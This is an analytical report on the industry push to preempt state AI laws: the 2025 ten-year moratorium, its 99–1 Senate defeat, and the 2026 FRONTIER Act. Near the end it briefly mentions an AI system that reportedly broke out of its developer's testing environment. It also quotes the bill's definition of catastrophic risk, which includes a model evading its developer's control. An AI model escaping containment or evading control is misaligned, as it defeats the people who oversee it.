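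None of these figures is an independent estimate of what differences between state AI laws cost a small company, and nobody in the debate produced a credible one. The best evidence for CTA is probably still qualitative. Engine, which speaks for startups, considers the lack of consistency a bigger problem than any single rule, and a company with one lawyer, or none, would probably struggle to track a dozen chatbot laws cheaply.

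### Which protections states could still have enforced

Shapiro told senators that states could still act against deception and discrimination through technology-neutral laws. Another supporter, the Alliance for the Future (2025), told them the same thing on May 28. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, countered that the bill would block any state law touching an AI system, including those that allow suits for fraud and wrongful death. Its members earn their living from such suits, so it had as much at stake as CTA did. Each side was partly right, as applying the House text to three kinds of law shows.

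Suppose a state used a general ban on deceptive business practices to sue a company whose chatbot gives customers false information about refunds. The ban does not mention AI, and on the more natural reading it does not "regulate" AI, so the moratorium would not have blocked the suit. The company could have argued, however, that penalizing a chatbot's statements does regulate the chatbot. The state would then have needed the exception for generally applicable laws, which, read literally, would not have covered the ban. A court would probably have let the suit proceed, but the company would have had a defense that it does not have today.

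The civil-society groups also argued in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* that without state transparency rules, regulators would often find it "virtually impossible" to learn enough about an AI system to enforce even general laws. This overstates the difficulty, because an attorney general can subpoena a company's records. But investigators need a reason to start looking, and a job applicant who does not know that software rejected her is unlikely to complain.

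The moratorium would clearly have stopped Colorado from enforcing its AI Act, which included a duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Haykel and Cantwell both reached that conclusion. The act applied only to AI and imposed documentation duties that federal law did not. It carried civil penalties, so the House exception for criminal law would not have covered it. The moratorium would also have blocked the replacement act that Colorado passed in 2026, because that act is specific to AI as well.

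Colorado's ordinary civil rights laws would probably have survived the moratorium, and CTA could say that they already prohibit the harm. But Fu and Phillips-Robins explained that discrimination law usually applies after someone has been harmed, and mainly to the employer or landlord who made the decision. It is harder to sue the company that supplied the software. Colorado's Act put duties on that company before anyone used its product. Existing law was no substitute for those duties, even if they were badly designed, as the state's governor thought.

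The hardest case is Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which extended the state's protection of a person's name and likeness to the voice, including a simulated voice. Haykel thought that if a singer sued over an AI imitation, the outcome would depend on how much of the statute the court examined. The 2024 amendment alone would appear to single out AI, and the moratorium would block it. Read as part of the whole statute, the amendment would appear to close a gap in an old property right that applies to everyone. Cantwell was also unsure and wrote only that the law "could be preempted". The court would also have had to decide whether a private suit by the singer counts as enforcement by a state. Any criminal penalty for the imitation would have survived under the House text but not under the Senate's version of June 5.

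The moratorium's effect on many other laws was also uncertain. Haykel examined 16 state laws and rated six as likely void, eight as possibly void and two as safe. The eight included New York's limits on addictive social media feeds for children. Nobody in the debate had described these limits as AI regulation, but they govern algorithms that the bill's definitions seem to cover. Cantwell listed 17 states whose privacy laws let people opt out of automated profiling, and thought the moratorium would stop states from enforcing those opt-outs. Shapiro's assurance is reasonably accurate for the oldest and most general statutes, but wrong for laws written for AI. It would have taken years of litigation to find out whether it was right about the laws in between.

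### What Congress preempted in the 1990s

Both CTA letters cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent. For three years, it barred states and localities from imposing new taxes on internet access, or taxes that singled out online commerce or applied to the same online sale more than once. States that already taxed internet access could continue, and the Act didn't affect state consumer protection and privacy laws. The AI moratorium would have lasted ten years rather than three and would have suspended existing laws.

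Congress extended the tax ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Supporters of the AI moratorium can fairly cite this as a temporary pause that worked well enough for Congress to keep. But it also gives anyone worried about a ten-year gap in protection reason to think the gap might last longer.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996, CTA's other example, is a weaker precedent. It permanently overrides state and local rules that prevent a company from offering telecommunications service. But the same section lets states protect public safety, service quality and consumers' rights, as long as they treat competitors evenly. The Act also imposed extensive federal regulation, such as requiring established phone companies to connect their networks to those of new rivals.

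Section 230 of the 1996 Act suits CTA's argument better, though neither letter mentioned it. It blocks state-law claims that would hold websites liable for what their users post. It has no expiry date, and Congress set up no regulator in place of state law. The Center for American Progress answered that Congress was resolving an existing conflict, since courts had disagreed about whether a site that moderated its users' posts became liable for them. AI companies could point to no comparable disagreement among courts in 2025. Some critics also blame Section 230 for the worst abuses of the platforms it protected, so the two sides disagree about whether it succeeded.

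Fu and Phillips-Robins found that, outside internet policy, Congress rarely preempts state law without a federal replacement. The closest precedent for what CTA wanted may be airline deregulation in 1978, when Congress cut back federal rules and barred states from regulating rates, routes and services, but kept federal regulation of aviation safety.

The history of car emissions and food labeling rules also undercuts the idea that a pause would help Congress legislate. Carmakers opposed national emissions standards until several states began to follow California, and food manufacturers asked for federal labeling rules once many states were considering their own. Both industries accepted federal regulation because they feared the growing number of state laws more. A ten-year moratorium would have removed that fear for technology companies before Congress acted, and with it much of their reason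 to support the national framework that CTA said the pause was for.

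## The Senate's 99–1 vote and the association's later requests

After the parliamentarian approved the moratorium on June 27, 2025, Cruz needed only a simple majority to keep it in the budget bill, but it was not clear that he had one. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, and four of them had opposed the provision since the Senate debate began, according to Andrews's IAPP article *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. If those four and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike it, their 51 votes would be a majority.

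### The five-year compromise

One of the four was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, an advocate of online safety laws for children. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act to protect musicians' voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on new terms. The pause would last five years instead of ten, and states could keep enforcing laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's image or likeness. The new terms kept the link to broadband money.

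A state law qualified for the exemptions only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics said that this condition undid the exemptions. The ELVIS Act, written to stop AI imitations of singers, burdens AI more than other technologies by design, so it could fail the test even though the exemptions were meant to protect it. A court might decide that the harm justified the burden, which would then not be "undue", but the law could still fail as disproportionate. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the text could bring a flood of lawsuits and a different kind of patchwork. Cantwell called it "Section 230 on steroids" because she thought it would shield AI and social media companies from both lawsuits and state regulation.

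The compromise also probably would not have produced the single national market that CTA wanted. Cruz presented the pause as optional for states, and the $500 million fund would have given each of the 56 states and territories about $9 million if split equally. Critics expected many states with AI laws to turn the money down, which would have left companies facing the same laws in those states.

TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed the deal. Its president, Linda Moore, said it would give Congress a chance to write a national framework, much as CTA had argued. She described the measure as a pause on state laws about "AI model development", but the text also covered laws on the use of AI. The distinction between development and use became important when Congress returned to preemption in 2026.

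The deal lasted less than a day. Blackburn withdrew, and Alvarez quotes her statement that the provision could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Cantwell had already introduced an amendment with Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, to strike the whole provision. She then offered the same amendment with Blackburn, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

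Early on July 1, during an overnight session on amendments to the budget bill, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted with the majority. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep it. Cruz told the chamber that President Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and he partly blamed "outside interests" for its failure.

The House could have restored the moratorium, but some Republicans there, including Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, had said they would not vote for a final bill that contained it. The House accepted the Senate's version, and Trump signed it on July 4.

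### A vote against preemption, or against one text

The 99–1 vote looks like a rejection of preemption itself. Cantwell presented it that way, saying the Senate had agreed that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* later described the vote as rejecting a broad federal preemption proposal.

Alvarez reached a different conclusion, although her report for the Center for American Progress opposes preemption. She wrote that the moratorium failed because Cruz's staff had to alter it to fit the reconciliation rules and because their vague wording covered more than he said it did, not because almost all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws. Her reading deserves some weight, because opponents of preemption could easily have used the vote as proof that the idea was dead. But she was also warning readers about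 a new attempt, which gave her a reason to argue that the idea still had support.

The arithmetic supports her claim. After Blackburn changed sides, the amendment was likely to pass with or without the other Republicans, so a senator who still favored the moratorium gained nothing by voting to keep it. The 48 votes beyond the 51 that decided the matter are therefore much weaker evidence of what those senators wanted.

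Cruz and Blackburn, who sponsored the failed compromise, both voted to strip out the moratorium, but within nine months both were working on preemption again. Cruz pledged to bring the proposal back and included it in a legislative framework in September 2025. In March 2026, four people told the newsletter Transformer that he would lead the push for a bill based on the White House's recommendations (*The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*). Blackburn released her own draft that month. It would preempt state laws on how developers of the most advanced AI manage catastrophic risk, according to the National Law Review.

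Still, clearer drafting would not have resolved Blackburn's objection, and her vote mattered most. On the Senate floor she said that Congress had "proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", listed bills on online privacy and digital imitations that had never passed, and said that the states had acted instead. In the statement that Alvarez quotes, she said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. The civil-society groups had made much the same complaint, and CTA's own 2023 framework would have preempted state laws only once national rules were in place.

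The vote is therefore better evidence that senators opposed preemption without federal rules than that they opposed preemption in general. It does not show that a bill combining preemption with federal rules would have passed. Alvarez pointed out that, outside reconciliation, any such bill would need 60 votes and so some support from Democrats.

### From ten years to no number

CTA kept asking for a pause after the Senate vote. On July 30, 2025, it wrote in *CTA Focused on Advancing Pro-innovation AI Policy* that it had called on Congress to halt "the flurry of state-level bills" and pressed for a national AI law. In the same article, it praised the AI Action Plan, policy recommendations that the White House had published that month.

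In a September 10 statement to a Senate subcommittee, CTA (2025) commended the plan for "calling for a moratorium" on the patchwork of state regulation. This overstated the plan, which proposed that federal agencies steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules but did not ask Congress to suspend those rules.

A week later, on September 17, Fabrizio told a House subcommittee that CTA "strongly urges Congress to adopt a 10-year moratorium" on enforcing state and local AI laws. CTA's letters to Congress had asked for the same length and given the same reasons, but Fabrizio was more open about who would benefit. She said the patchwork of state laws also created unnecessary costs for global companies and deterred investment, whereas the letters had presented large companies mainly as the ones that could cope with it.

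Fabrizio also said more than Shapiro had in June about what should follow the pause. She asked for clear baseline expectations on explaining, documenting and testing AI systems, without uniform mandates that would "smother" small firms. She also asked for liability rules that would protect AI companies from speculative lawsuits. She did not say why Congress would need ten years to write these policies.

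In October CTA answered a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for advice on which regulations to remove. CTA asked the office to recommend federal laws that would preempt "conflicting and overburdensome" state requirements on AI development, and to "formally call for a moratorium on state AI laws". This time CTA did not specify how long the moratorium should last.

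In the same filing, CTA asked for light federal rules. It proposed that organizations following the voluntary risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) count as compliant for AI governance purposes. But it also wanted the administration to rewrite that framework, partly because state bills had begun to use it as a baseline. CTA asked the government to end the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made under President Biden. It also proposed a federal privacy law that would preempt state laws and give individuals no right to sue.

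Republican leaders in the House tried again in November to preempt state AI laws and considered using the annual defense bill to do it. Trump supported them, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). Congress left preemption out of that bill, and on December 11 Trump issued an executive order instead. The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told the science office to recommend a law preempting state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. It also led to a Justice Department task force, whose first case challenged Colorado's AI law.

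Shapiro praised the order the same day in CTA's *AI Regulation Must Happen at the Federal Level, CTA CEO Says* (2025). He said it gave companies "breathing room" and gave lawmakers time to write national policy, the same argument CTA had made for the moratorium. The order could not provide that breathing room by itself, because a president cannot suspend a state statute by executive order. State AI laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them or a legislature backed down under pressure. Shapiro now counted more than 1,200 "conflicting" state bills and over 100 that had passed in 2025. The second figure was more useful than those in the letters, which included only counts of bills.

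By January 2026 CTA had stopped using the word "moratorium". Its January 14 statement to a House subcommittee (CTA, 2026) repeats much of the September 10 statement word for word, including the request that Congress "enshrine the national framework". But CTA now praised the Action Plan for calling for "an end to" the patchwork, whereas it had earlier praised the plan for calling for a moratorium. The change may only have corrected a mistake about the plan, but it fits CTA's later statements, which all ask for a national framework and do not mention a pause.

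The White House published its own framework for legislation on March 20. It covered child safety, copyright, liability and preemption, and called on Congress to pass a law by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary, *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026). CTA welcomed the framework in *One Nation, One Rulebook, CTA Lauds Administration's National AI Framework* (2026) and asked for a single standard "passed by Congress and signed into law by the President". It also agreed that children need special protection and that harmful deepfakes should be regulated. Cruz and Blackburn had tried to exempt state laws on much the same subjects from the moratorium nine months earlier, but CTA did not say whether states could keep such laws.

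CTA did not give a number of years in any of its statements from January, March or June 2026. Fabrizio's testimony of September 2025 appears to be the last time it asked for ten. The new request could still displace state laws for longer than the old one, because a moratorium expires, while a federal law that preempts state rules normally lasts until Congress changes it. CTA did stop asking for preemption first, and went back to asking for preemption and national rules together.

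### A three-year freeze and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first bipartisan proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic AI model, had persuaded her to support one.

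Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt state laws for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast (2026), states could still regulate how people and companies use AI within their borders, but not how developers build it. CTA's members would gain much less from this than from the moratorium, because most companies that sell consumer products with AI in them do not build advanced models, and many of the state laws they worry about concern use. Use and development are also hard to separate. A state that requires a companion chatbot to respond safely when a user mentions self-harm is regulating a use of AI, but the company may have to change how it builds the chatbot to comply.

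CTA had "enthusiastically" supported the moratorium in May 2025, but its response to the draft was friendly and noncommittal. In *CTA Welcomes Dedicated Bipartisan Collaboration on AI Policy* (2026), Fabrizio, by then chief executive as well as president, welcomed the sponsors' collaboration and said that the draft "helps advance the conversation". She did not mention the three-year limit or the powers that states would keep. Eight days after her statement, another CTA executive, Michael Petricone, listed "a national, preemptive AI framework" among the things Congress should work on instead of an antitrust bill (*AICOA Moves Us in the Wrong Direction*, 2026).

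Consumer groups disliked the draft for the opposite reason. In a June letter, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and its allies wrote that they did not oppose a national approach but wanted floor preemption: "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." They said Congress should not displace state laws in any area until it offered far stronger protection there.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan, with two more sponsors from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill they had developed from the draft. It would set a uniform national standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors still warned about a patchwork of state laws, but their arguments were now mostly about safety. Erin Houchin, an Indiana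 Republican, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

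Duties would depend on a developer's size over the previous three years:

- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess whether its safeguards were adequate.

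These thresholds exclude nearly all the startups and small businesses on whose behalf CTA had argued for the moratorium. Those companies would have no obligations under the bill, but they would also gain little from it. If the bill preempts only what its sponsors describe, states could still enforce their laws on chatbots, deepfakes and automated hiring, which affect far more companies than rules on catastrophic risk do. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive some of the reports that developers file.

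In early September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the moratorium had started, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 other AI-related bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
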